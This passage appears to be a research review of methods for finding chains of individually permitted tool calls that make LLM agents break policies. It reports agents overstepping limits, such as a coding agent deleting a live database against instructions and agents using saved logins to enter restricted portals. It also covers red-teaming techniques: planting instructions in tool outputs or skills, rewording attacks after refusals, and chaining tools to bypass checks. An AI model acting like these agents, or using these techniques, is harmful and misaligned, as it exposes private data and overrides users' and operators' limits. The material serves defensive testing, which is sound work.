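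Many of the resulting chains work only in theory, so a language model checks each one and discards those that no realistic task would need.

The backward search saves a lot of work on the salary agent. Suppose the catalogue listed share_link as a sink. share_link takes a page, which save_page supplies, and save_page can get the salaries from read_salaries either directly or through summarise. If no tool appears twice, that leaves two chains to test. The other ten leaking sequences of up to four calls only add an unnecessary call.

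### Repairing the prompt

For each chain, a language model writes a request for the agent to carry out the steps of a plausible task in the right order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and records a trace, which also includes the agent's reasoning and any errors. If the agent strays from the chain, the language model compares the trace with the intended chain to identify the cause. For example, a later step may have needed a file that didn't exist, or the agent may have stopped to ask for permission or chosen a different tool.

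The language model then edits the prompt near the point of failure, without changing the steps that already work. For example, the salary agent might read the list, answer in the chat and stop. The repair would add an instruction to save the list as a page and pass the page's identifier to share_link. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row, and gives up when it reaches a limit on time or calls.

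On a sample of 200 chains, repair raised the share of runs in which agents followed the chain from 27.05% to 95.45%, and the share of prompts that passed the five-run test from 9.5% to 92.5%. If every original prompt had had the same 27% chance of working, only about 0.14% would have passed the test, rather than 9.5%. Some chains must therefore have been easy to produce and others nearly impossible, so a tester who repeated the original prompts would mostly see the easy chains again.

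Once a prompt is reliable, ChainFuzzer adds a harmful test input and watches the sink. It puts the input either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads, such as a web page. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer rewords the input and tries again.

The oracle depends on the type of sink. For code, templates and databases, the input must produce a visible effect. A web request must go to an internal address that outsiders should not reach. For system commands, the input only has to influence the command passed to the function, which is a weaker standard.

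### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source applications, including LangChain and the personal assistant OpenClaw. Each had at least 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, while ChainFuzzer used the older GPT-4o for its own language tasks.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Tools that count as sinks | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
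| Chains with a reliable prompt | 2,213 |
| Confirmed flaws | 365 |
| Confirmed flaws that needed several tools | 302 |

All but one of the applications had at least one flaw. Command execution accounted for 121 flaws, web requests for 97, code execution for 79, databases for 45 and templates for 23. The search took 3.4 hours per application on average, and the first flaw appeared after about 19 minutes. The search used roughly 100 tool calls for each candidate chain.

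The researchers also removed one component at a time.

| Version | Confirmed flaws | Sink types covered |
|---|---|---|
| Full ChainFuzzer | 365 | 5 |
| Without the backward search for chains | 63 | 3 |
| Without prompt repair | 96 | 4 |
| Without rewording after a refusal | 132 | 5 |

The first of these losses is almost inevitable, because 63 is also the number of flaws that needed only one tool. The loss without prompt repair is more informative, because the chains were still in the code but the agent followed too few of them for ChainFuzzer to confirm the flaws. The last row suggests that the model's refusals hid many flaws without removing them.

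Developers may need to make fewer repairs than there are flaws. The 302 flaws that needed several tools end in at most 199 sink tools, which means many of these flaws must share a sink. One stricter check in a tool that runs commands might block several chains.

### Did the flaws really need several tools?

A chain of four calls may end in a harmful effect that the fourth call could have produced alone. A test of single tools would have found that flaw. One way to check is to run the last tool alone from the chain's starting state and see whether the harm still occurs.

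*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a system that reads the source code of MCP servers, without running an agent, and looks for chains of up to four tools that lead from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. In one example, a tool refuses any command that contains a forbidden word but doesn't check inside the script files it runs, and another tool on the same server can write a script that contains the word. Both tools have legitimate uses, and only using them together bypasses the check.

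SCAN-MCP examined 10,121 servers and reported 8,422 chains, most of them unconfirmed. The researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, tested all 20 chains reported for those servers and confirmed 19. When they called only the final tool in each confirmed chain, with several kinds of input, the harmful effect never occurred. The sample is small, and the 19 chains came from only nine servers, but this is good evidence that those chains needed more than one call.

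Wu and colleagues report no such control for their 302 flaws. Their figures leave room for doubt about whether the flaws needed several tools, since a tool that runs any command it receives could be dangerous even without the calls before it. SCAN-MCP's result makes it more plausible that most of the flaws did, but the two systems tested different software.

### Missed chains and unlikely ones

Wu and colleagues checked 200 of ChainFuzzer's candidate chains by hand. Of the 740 links between tools, 714 were real dependencies, and 183 of the chains (91.5%) contained no false link. This check measures precision, the share of reported chains that are real. They did not measure recall, the share of real chains that ChainFuzzer finds, because that would require a complete list of the chains in each application.

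ChainFuzzer can miss a chain at every stage. Its catalogue has no entry for sending an email or deleting a file. The dependency rules may miss a link, the language model may discard a strange but workable chain, and ChainFuzzer never found a reliable prompt for 175 candidate chains. Results from SCAN-MCP give some idea of how many real chains filters can discard. When Zha and colleagues switched off its filters for doubtful findings, the number of confirmed chains in their sample rose from 19 to 27, but the number of reports to check rose from 20 to 96.

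A larger gap for permission testing is that ChainFuzzer's five sink types are standard injection flaws, which would be wrong in almost any organisation. They don't cover rules about who may read a salary. If share_link sends a web request, ChainFuzzer might list it as a sink, but its oracle would then check for a request to a forbidden internal address. In the salary leak the request goes to the usual service, so ChainFuzzer would follow the whole chain and report no flaw.

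In 225 of the 365 flaws (62%), the attacker was the user, whose own request contained the harmful input. Such a flaw is serious when the agent runs on a company's public server, because a customer could run commands there, but it matters much less on the user's own computer, where the user can run commands anyway. The other 140 flaws started from outside content. Flaws involving web requests were the only type that started more often from outside content than from the user's request, probably because agents often take addresses from the pages they read.

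Finally, a repaired prompt shows only that a chain is possible. ChainFuzzer tells the agent which steps to take and keeps correcting the instructions until the agent takes them, so a 95% success rate doesn't measure how likely the chain is when someone asks for help with a bug. A permissions test only has to show that a chain is possible, but a developer deciding which of 18 flaws to fix first would also want to know which ones ordinary requests come close to triggering.

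### Keeping whatever is new

Coverage feedback of the kind Pythia uses reveals little about what an agent does, because the same few lines of code may pass along every call, whether it reads a file or overwrites one. Zhang and colleagues therefore built VeriGrey, which searches for successful prompt injections using the sequence of tool calls as feedback. Each test has an ordinary user task, such as fixing a bug, and an attacker's goal, such as sending out a secret file. VeriGrey plants instructions in a tool's output, then runs the following loop.

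1. Choose one of the planted texts kept so far.
2. Have a language model rewrite it so that the agent is more likely to comply.
3. Run the agent on the user's task and record its tool calls.
4. If the agent achieved the attacker's goal, save the text and trace as a witness.
5. If it did not, but the sequence of calls is new, keep the text for further rewriting. Otherwise discard it.

VeriGrey creates more variations of texts that led to new patterns of tool calls. It adds one further variation if the agent called a tool for the first time, one if it called two particular tools in a row for the first time, and one if the whole sequence of calls is new.

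Suppose the salary agent also reads comments that strangers can write, and that so far it has only called read_salaries and then summarise. A planted comment leads it to call read_salaries, summarise and save_page. The tool save_page, the pair summarise and save_page, and the full sequence are all new, so VeriGrey makes three variations of the comment. Another comment leads the agent to call read_salaries and then save_page directly. Only the pair and the sequence are new this time, so VeriGrey makes two variations. Neither comment has leaked anything, but both bring the agent within one call of the leak. A fuzzer that recorded only success or failure would treat them like a comment that the agent ignored.

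VeriGrey records the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how different two sets of arguments must be to count as new. If any difference is enough, saving a page under another title would count as new behavior, and the fuzzer would keep nearly everything. If only the names count, the fuzzer would treat sharing the menu and sharing the salaries as the same behavior.

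### How much of the gain comes from the feedback?

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated agents for office work, messaging, travel and banking. They ran one test campaign for each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks, with up to 100 agent runs per campaign, and measured the share of the attacker's goals that the agent achieved at least once. For comparison, they wrote a black-box fuzzer that ignores the sequence of calls and rewrites the planted text without considering the user's task.

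| Model running the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The researchers describe the result for GPT-4.1 as a 33% gain, but it is a gain of 33 percentage points, which nearly doubles the success rate. The gains on the other two models were much smaller. The black-box fuzzer was the researchers' own version of an existing tool, AgentVigil, whose code was not available. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well they rebuilt it.

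VeriGrey differs from the black-box fuzzer in its feedback, which tracks tool sequences, and in its tailored rewriting, which makes the text more persuasive. An experiment with GPT-4.1 removed each feature separately. Without the feedback, VeriGrey's success rate fell from 70.7% to 59.6%. Without the tailored rewriting, it fell to 44.0%, about six points above the black-box fuzzer. Most of VeriGrey's gain over that fuzzer therefore comes from the rewriting.

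The feedback helped most on the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which usually take more steps. It doubled the success rate on those goals, from 21.6% to 43.3%. This makes sense, because the fuzzer can detect partial progress only when a goal takes more than one call, and longer goals give it more chances to do so. A chain that breaks a policy has multiple steps by definition, so the feedback may help more in a permission test than it did across all goals here. Persuading the agent matters less in a permission test, since the tester can ask openly for the calls or send them from a script.

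### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey on Gemini CLI with ten attack goals. VeriGrey achieved nine and the black-box fuzzer six. The three extra goals all involved files outside the agent's working folder. Many of Gemini CLI's tools can access only that folder, but its command-line tool has no such limit, so the restriction gave little protection.

Failed attempts can help, as in one of the three. The agent twice accepted the planted instructions but failed to carry them out. Each attempt tried a different command, and a later one worked. Ten goals on a single bug-fixing task are too few to measure how large VeriGrey's advantage is on real agents.

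The other case study used OpenClaw, an agent that users extend with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that anyone can publish. The researchers took ten malicious skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Only one of the original skills made the agent do harm. After VeriGrey rewrote them, all ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2, within 20 runs per skill. A model's refusal of one version of an attack is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse the next. The results aren't evidence for sequence feedback, because the researchers report no black-box results for these skills.

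### Danger or novelty?

ChainFuzzer's great advantage is that it spends no time on chains that end harmlessly. To do this, it needs a catalogue written in advance and the tools' source code. A company that uses a supplier's tools over the internet usually doesn't have that code. VeriGrey needs only a record of the calls, and it can find call sequences that nobody had thought of.

However, novelty is a poor guide when there are many tools. Even the salary agent has 185 valid sequences of up to four calls. Each is new the first time the fuzzer tries it, but only 12 leak the salaries. With a hundred tools, a fuzzer could keep finding new sequences for months without coming near a breach. VeriGrey limits this problem by always writing its planted text to steer the agent towards a particular goal. Its oracle is based on the same goal, so it too can detect only harm that someone described beforehand.

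The two methods could benefit from sharing their traces. When an agent strays from the intended chain, ChainFuzzer treats the prompt as faulty and repairs it. But the sequence the agent followed instead may break a policy in some other way. Running the oracle on every trace, including those from failed prompts, would catch these violations with very little extra work, and a new sequence could become the starting point for another search.

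### Starting from a written policy

A policy can define both where the search begins and where it ends. For the salary agent, the search would begin at any tool that returns salaries and end at any tool that can make text readable outside. It would also need a rule for which paths are acceptable, such as those that remove the figures along the way.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind, called KnotScryer. It summarises what each skill accepts, returns and affects. It links one skill to another if the first skill's output fits the second's input, the agent can see that output, the agent can supply that input, and the skills' files contain evidence for this. Among 1,062 popular skills, only 1.48% of the output and input pairs with compatible types met all these conditions.

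Each KnotScryer policy specifies a source, a forbidden sink and the conditions that make the flow acceptable. The search follows the links and tracks how far the policy has advanced towards a violation. If the salary tools were skills, the search would start tracking when read_salaries returned private data and continue as save_page accepted it. It would report a violation when share_link published the page without authorisation. If a skill in between removed the figures, the search would mark that path as safe and abandon it. The search also records where the data came from, for the same purpose as the salary mark in the solver example.

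KnotScryer comes with four general policies, such as keeping private data from unauthorised recipients. A company could add its own by stating the source, the sink and the exceptions. But the search keeps no running total, so it could not check a daily spending limit. It also ignores data passed between skills through shared files, whereas ChainFuzzer includes such data.

KnotScryer found 612 chains among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's review. Li and colleagues tested every chain in an isolated network, with three agent frameworks and three models. They planted instructions in the outside content that the first skill reads, and the attack succeeded in 79.2% of cases on average. An attack counted as successful if the agent went on to run the last skill in the chain. This is good evidence that outsiders can steer agents along these chains, but confirming that private data reached somewhere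 it should not would be stronger evidence.

The researchers did make that check in a case study. An agent with one skill for reading email and another for sending it passed confidential contract amounts to an outsider. When they removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent sent nothing.

A Cisco scanner that examines one skill at a time rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It flagged at least one skill in 522 others. A company that refused every flagged skill would have avoided those 522 chains, but it would not have learned which combinations were dangerous and might have given up many useful skills.

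Li and colleagues say they cannot measure recall, but one of their experiments suggests it is low. On the popular skills, KnotScryer reported 13 chains. Without the requirement that the agent can see the first skill's output, it reported 126, and 40% of the attacks on those succeeded. At least 50 of the 126 chains must therefore have worked on some framework, several times the 13 that the full version reported. The strict rules make the reports more reliable but also discard many working chains.

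A search over tools or skills also can't settle cases that depend on the details of a call. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test cases for ten families of policy in *AgentPolicyForge*, and every violating case uses a permitted tool. Whether a call breaks the policy depends on the arguments, the resource or the circumstances. A graph can show that share_link may follow save_page, but someone still has to run the calls with the salaries and with the menu.

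### Taking the limit from the request

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, apply a policy that changes with each request: an agent should send a third party only what the user asked it to send or what the task requires. Suppose a payment record contains a date, an amount, a card number and a security code, and the user asks the agent to email the date and amount to an auditor. If the agent sends the whole record, the over-exposed data are

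sent data − (requested data ∪ necessary data) = {card number, security code}.

AgentRaft builds a graph of the tools, finds paths from tools that read private data to tools that send data out, and writes a natural request for each path. It chooses which fields each request asks for, so the oracle has an exact list of those fields. For every other field, three language models vote on whether the task would fail without it. People checked the 319 chains that AgentRaft reported in four simulated agents and confirmed 295 (92.5%).

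The researchers also measured recall for the links in the graph, which Wu and colleagues did not do for ChainFuzzer. AgentRaft found 653 of 720 links (90.7%). A chain is lost if any of its links is missing, so if the misses are independent, a three-link chain has only about a 75% chance of being complete.

In the office scenario, AgentRaft needed 150 prompts to find 75 of 76 known leaking chains, while undirected prompts with the same judges found nine. The known chains came from AgentRaft's own confirmed reports, so the comparison shows how much faster a guided search is, but not how many chains both methods missed. When the researchers ran the same tests on five widely used agents, including Claude Code and Codex, 759 of the 2,337 chains that the agents followed (32.5%) exposed more data than they should have, and none of the leaks in either test required an attacker.

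However, AgentRaft's policy protects the user, not the company. If an employee asks the salary agent to publish the salary list, AgentRaft would report nothing, because every figure on the page counts as data the employee requested.

### Searching through conversation

Mishra and colleagues come closest to starting from an operator's own rules. They wrote 20 policies for a flight-booking agent and trained a language model, called an auditor, to provoke violations. The auditor plays a customer and sees only the agent's replies. It gets a full reward the first time the agent breaks a policy in a conversation, half the second time and nothing after that, so that it doesn't keep repeating one easy success. It also gets smaller rewards for leading the agent to tools it has not yet used and for behaving like a plausible customer.

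In 50 conversations, the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 of the 20 policies, compared with seven for a larger model without that training. The auditors' total fell to 11 when coded checks replaced the unreliable language-model judge. But under the same checks, a simulated customer with no training to look for violations exposed 12 by cooperating with the agent and completing its bookings.

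The cooperative customer did well because it got further through the booking process. With one of the best trained auditors, the agent made 461 searches, six holds, three bookings and no cancellations. Many of the policies apply only when the agent books or changes something, so most conversations never tested them. In one conversation, the auditor kept asking for seats for eight passengers, but the agent never tried to book, so the rule on passenger numbers was never tested. The lack of a violation in that conversation is therefore almost no evidence that the agent would follow the rule.

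A tester could use prompt repair for such a test by writing down a chain that ends in a booking for too many passengers, repairing the prompt until the agent reaches the booking step, and checking the trace against the coded rule. The repairs would have to stop at that step, because an agent that finds the flights, checks the seats and then declines to book for too large a group has done what the policy requires. ChainFuzzer treats every departure from the chain as something to correct, so it would try to correct this refusal too.

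## Do agents break policies this way when nobody attacks them?

An agent's permissions can allow a breaching chain, such as the one that leaks the salaries, for years without the agent ever following it. ChainFuzzer's repaired prompts suggest that the agent will usually make those calls when someone steers it towards them. How often it would publish the salaries in ordinary work, with nobody steering it, depends instead on what employees ask for, what the files contain and how the model interprets a vague request.

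*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) shows that the existence of a chain doesn't reliably predict whether a model will carry it out. The researchers gave nine models the same request and the same skills. Some models completed the whole chain, downloading a file and then executing it, while others refused almost everything. In a control test, compliance was highest, at 17 times out of 18, with no skills installed. Removing a risky combination of skills therefore doesn't make a compliant model more likely to refuse.

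### When an adversary plans the chain

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, measured how often agents finish a chain that an adversary has planned. A language model planned 483 chains of two to six calls, and a second component ran each call to check that it worked. In one chain, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything, and finally to free some disk space by deleting all archives. That destroys the last copy. (A forgetful user could make the same three requests over a month.)

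Agents running on eight models made the final call in 80.0% of cases after one request for it, and in 91.2% within three requests. But Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the conversation as if they had already happened, so the agents decided only on the last call. The chain also mattered less than these rates suggest. In 390 cases, a single request for the same final result succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. The strongest model tested was GPT-4.1, which also planned the chains and judged the results.

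The researchers then instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. This cut the success rate on the first request from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third request the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the instruction.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoSkill*, automated the planning by treating it as a shortest-path problem, like finding a route on a map. They draw a link from one skill to another if the first supplies something the second needs. The link's weight, between 0 and 1, is the share of the second skill's needs that the first one meets. A chain scores highly if its links have high weights and its first and last skills are rated as risky. The weights are multiplied together, whereas route-finding algorithms add up distances, so each link gets the distance

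distance = −log(weight).

A perfect link has distance 0, and a link of weight 0.5 has distance 0.69. The shortest route between a given start and end is then the chain with the highest score, and a standard algorithm can list the best few chains without trying every order.

A defensive tester could rank candidate chains in the same way. However, the graph distinguishes only seven kinds of capability, such as files, databases and network access, so a tool that reads salary files would look the same as one that reads canteen menu files.

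When Liu and colleagues planted instructions that steered agents towards these chains, agents running DeepSeek-V4 carried out the harmful effect in about 46% of tests on each of two agent programs. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 15.2% and 12.1%. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4, success averaged 35.2% for chains of two skills, 55.4% for three and 21.8% for six, which is a reason to search short chains first.

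They also ran all 380 of their tasks with nothing planted. They scored those runs only for how well the agent did its job, though the runs could also have shown how often such chains form by themselves.

### Listing workflows before writing tests

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, mostly study cases without an attacker. Their system, SafeAudit, looks for requests from well-meaning or careless users that lead an agent into unsafe sequences of calls, and estimates how many of these an existing benchmark would miss.

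SafeAudit first has a language model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and list 25 workflows that a user might trigger, along with the step where each could go wrong. The model then writes 20 user requests for each workflow, which gives 500 test cases. In one example, a user asks an email agent to forward the quarterly financials to the billing head. The agent searches for the email and then searches the contacts. The contact search returns two billing heads, one of them an outside contractor, and the agent sends the message to the first.

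To decide whether a case is new, Chen and colleagues don't compare its wording with the benchmark's. They compare what it would take to prevent it:

1. A language model turns each unsafe case in the existing benchmark into a rule for the agent, beginning "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
2. The researchers reduce these to a short list that covers the benchmark, typically 7 to 20 rules per environment.
3. They run the new cases with the first rule in the agent's instructions and discard every case that a judge now considers safe.
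4. They repeat this with each remaining rule.

The remaining cases count as uncovered. An agent that had learned everything it could from the benchmark would still get them wrong.

For comparison, the researchers generated 500 cases with each of two simpler methods. One prompted a language model directly for ways the agent might fail, and the other, SIRAJ, used a fixed list of risk categories. They tested on three benchmarks, each with four environments, in areas such as email, health, travel and online shopping. Across the twelve environments and three models, an average of 31% of SafeAudit's cases remained uncovered, compared with 22% for SIRAJ and 13% for the direct method. SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and model. Its averages for each benchmark were as follows.

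| Model running the agent | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentHarm | ToolSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 16% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59% | 8% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 15% | 22% |

All three models date from 2024. Llama's low rates probably don't mean it was careful, since it also failed about a third of a set of simple, harmless tasks. Among five models from 2025 tested in five Agent-SafetyBench environments, GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 6.6–13.4%, and Qwen3-32B the highest, at 27.8–46.4%.

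Chen and colleagues' percentages are the shares of the cases SafeAudit generated that existing benchmarks leave uncovered. The share was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations, although they summarise their results as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered. Nobody knows how SafeAudit's cases relate to all the unsafe things an agent might do.

### How much does the judge matter?

A small language model, trained for the task and with a reported accuracy of 91.5%, judged whether each run was unsafe. When GPT-4.1 judged four of the environments instead, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for email, rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for banking and barely changed for travel. SafeAudit still beat the comparison method in all four, so the ranking looks sound, but the individual rates could easily be off by ten percentage points.

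The procedure removes many of the judge's random errors, but it would not remove a systematic one, such as disapproving of every transfer made without confirmation. A case drops out the first time the judge calls it safe, and the email environment has 12 rules, so the judge would have to misjudge harmless behavior 12 times for a case to count. The procedure also discards most occasional failures. If an agent went wrong nine times in ten under every rule, it would have only a 28% chance of failing all 12 times.

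A bigger problem is that the users are not entirely innocent, since SafeAudit's instructions for writing test cases call for pressure and deception in the requests. The instructions also require the model to drop any pattern that a simple rule would block, which is close to asking for a high score on the researchers' own measure. The direct method's instructions contain no such request, so some of SafeAudit's lead may come from this difference rather than from listing the workflows first.

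The researchers also did not test whether each call in an unsafe sequence would have passed a per-call check. For example, checking each recipient against an approved list would have stopped the financials from reaching the contractor. The results are good evidence that agents mishandle multi-step tasks in ways that benchmarks miss, but weaker evidence that agents break policies through sequences of individually permitted calls.

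### Several skills against one

A controlled comparison in *CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of combining skills. The researchers took publicly available skills that had each passed a security scan and wrote 60 tasks that each needed several of them. They ran each task twice, once with all the skills it needed and once with only one of them, keeping the model, request, policy, permissions and built-in tools the same.

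| Skills available | Runs that broke the policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 of 60 (8%) | 55 of 60 |
| Several | 41 of 60 (68%) | 55 of 60 |

The equal completion figures matter because an agent that can't complete a task also can't break the policy by completing it. A breach counted only if it had an actual effect, such as protected information reaching an outsider. But Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they chose which skill to keep for the control. If they often removed the skill that sends data or changes records, the gap is less surprising. Keeping only the last skill in the chain would have been a stricter test, similar to the one Zha and colleagues ran on their confirmed chains.

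In one of the 60 tasks, a recruiter asks the agent to assess a candidate, work out the next step and update the candidate's stage in the hiring system. One skill assesses the candidate, another recommends a final interview, and a third changes the record. The policy required separate authorisation for that change, and there was none, so the agent had treated a recommendation as an approval. The requests also steer the agent heavily. This one names all three skills and asks for the update outright, so the 68% measures what happens once someone has picked a risky combination.

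The main experiment left the choice of skills to the agent. It used 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business, with 49 to 73 skills available in each area. The requests didn't mention skills or suggest anything harmful. Across five models and three agent programs, agents broke the policy in 1,513 of 4,320 runs (35%). GPT-5.6 broke it least often on average, in 19% to 23% of runs depending on the program. Qwen3.6 broke it in 17% of runs in one program and 42% in another, so a rate measured for a model in one agent program may not hold in a different one.

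This is the best available figure for breaches by unattacked agents with many skills to choose from, but it has several weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues built each task around one of three risks, so 35% is not the rate for a typical office request. They ran each task once per setting and had a language model judge each run. They didn't repeat these tasks with single skills, so it isn't clear how many of the 1,513 breaches needed a combination of skills.

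They did look for combinations after an attacker had added a few harmless-looking skills, which raised the breach rate to 58%. GPT-5 examined the 1,162 runs that had newly broken the policy and traced every one to a chain that included an added skill. This perfect result is suspicious because 150 other cases went from a breach to none, so at least some results probably vary from run to run. If so, some of the new breaches should have been unrelated to the added skills. A model asked to find a chain behind a breach may find one whether or not it was the cause.

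*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports smaller effects for failures in which an agent confuses who has authorised what. Combining skills raised the share of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. In the same tests, attacks that carried data from one skill to another almost never worked on single skills but succeeded more than 33% of the time on combinations.

### Harmless skills and harmful requests

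Skills can also change behaviour without forming a chain. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) compared agents with and without skills that describe legitimate procedures. The study used 316 pairs of related requests, one harmless and one harmful, from three benchmarks covering online tools, computer use and a simulated household. The models were GPT-5.4-nano and four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

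The skills raised success on the harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by 10.3 points, from about 43% to 53%. For example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone, while the same agent with skills recognised the danger but still switched the microwave on.

Zhang and colleagues then followed individual requests. Of 151 runs that had been safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. These counts match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B, so they shouldn't be read as an average over all five models. In 24 of the 50 runs, the agent did something unsafe but never achieved the harmful goal, so an oracle that checked only for that goal would have missed them.

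The effect depended on how relevant the skills were. With randomly chosen skills, the unsafe rate was 43%, about the same as with none. On Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the relevant skills lowered the rate by 8 to 19 points. Good instructions seem to make an agent more willing or more able to act, whatever the purpose.

This experiment tested harmless skills with malicious requests, so it doesn't measure how often agents break policies for well-meaning users. It also makes the comparison in *CoSA* harder to interpret, because an agent with several skills has more procedures to follow as well as more ways to combine them, and either could increase breaches.

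### Legitimate requests

Wu and Gong, who built Sentinel, tested agents with cooperative users. Their 60 risky cases include the onboarding folder. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases.

That is less damning than it sounds, because the user asked for something forbidden and the researchers had removed every sign of the restriction from what the agent could see. A new employee would probably have shared the folder too. Only seven of the 60 cases were written to test leaks that build up over a session. In many of the others, a single wrong call breaks the policy, such as an email to a lawyer whose engagement has ended.

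Agents break policies far less often when the forbidden act is just using the wrong tool. *TACT-Bench* (2026) measures how often agents call a tool that the task's policy forbids while handling a legitimate request, for instance by paying a valid refund as store credit to an unapproved account. Three open-weight models did so on 4.35% to 6.76% of requests, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. These are not breaching chains, though, because a list of permitted tools for each task would prevent them.

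The rates range from zero to more than 90% largely because the tests differ. Strong models seem to follow restrictions on tools, but no model can reliably follow one it has no way of discovering. Call chains that breach a policy often fall between these two cases, because the relevant facts are in the trace but the agent has to connect them. Results for such chains vary a good deal between models, as they did in the calendar task with a disclosure limit. To estimate a deployed agent's rate from any of these results, a company would have to know how often its own requests resemble the test cases.

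### Incidents outside the laboratory

Reports of real incidents avoid the problem of invented tasks. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, and two proved to be wrong. In one of those two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error.

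Of the 199 incidents that met the criteria, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker. The agents were doing what their task required and missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the agent was doing its development work on the same database the live site used.

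The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. In the Replit control, the tests used a temporary database. Agents on five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. They wiped the live data in about half of the Replit runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Another case was based on an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals. In that case, agents used the browser's saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs.

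The controls make this strong evidence that agents cause harm without being attacked, and that current models still make the same mistakes. But the 18% to 33% applies only where the hazard is already present, and Wang and colleagues started from situations where an agent was known to have failed. Also, not all of the 62 incidents are breaching chains. In the Replit reconstruction, a single call that runs the tests does the damage. The call looks routine and is harmful only because of where the database is, so a per-call check would have the same trouble with it as with share_link. A search for sequences would find it only if the test environment reproduced the shared database.

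Incident reports also leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. A system built on generative AI took the action in 336 of them, and real harm followed in 81 of those (24%). The researchers warn that this share reflects which events they collected, not how risky it is to deploy an agent. Security researchers publish demonstrations, which by design harm nobody, while companies have little reason to publish a leak that no outsider noticed.

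A company may already have the data to measure how often its own agent breaks policy. If it keeps traces of the agent's past work, it can run its oracle over them and count how many contain a breach. For the salary agent, that means looking for salary figures in every page the agent has shared. The count will include breaches that nobody reported, and dividing it by the total number of traces gives the rate. The incident catalogues can't give a rate because they lack that total.

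## Can a search show that no breaching chain is left?

An agent with 50 tools can make 50⁵, or 312.5 million, different sequences of five calls, even ignoring their arguments. A script that ran 100 sequences a second would need 36 days to try them all. With two choices of arguments for every call, it would need more than three years.

A small search can check every sequence. For example, a script can try all 340 sequences of up to four calls on the salary agent. A solver can also prove that no breaching sequence of a fixed length exists. Neither result covers longer sequences, and most searches of real agents test only a sample.

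### What clean runs show

Suppose a tester draws 300 requests at random, runs the agent on each and finds no breach. If the agent breaks the policy in a fraction p of such runs, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.01, so the tester can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

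A rate of 1% may still be far too high. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day could break the policy five times a day and still have a 22% chance of passing the test. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 clean runs.

The calculation also requires independent runs. If a fuzzer keeps rewriting one prompt, 300 runs may provide little more evidence than one. If the oracle catches only 80% of breaches, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

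Above all, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If none of the 300 involved pay reviews, it does not cover pay reviews. SafeAudit's uncovered cases suggest that such gaps are common, and an attacker will look for them. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider defining safety as a low probability that a randomly drawn input leads to a dangerous action, and point out that this definition is useless against a malicious user.

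Random sampling is even weaker evidence that no breaching chain exists. If a tester draws 300 of the 312.5 million sequences and all are harmless, three million others could still break the policy. If exactly one sequence breaks it, the tester would need about 936 million random draws for a 95% chance of finding it, about three times as many as trying every sequence once.

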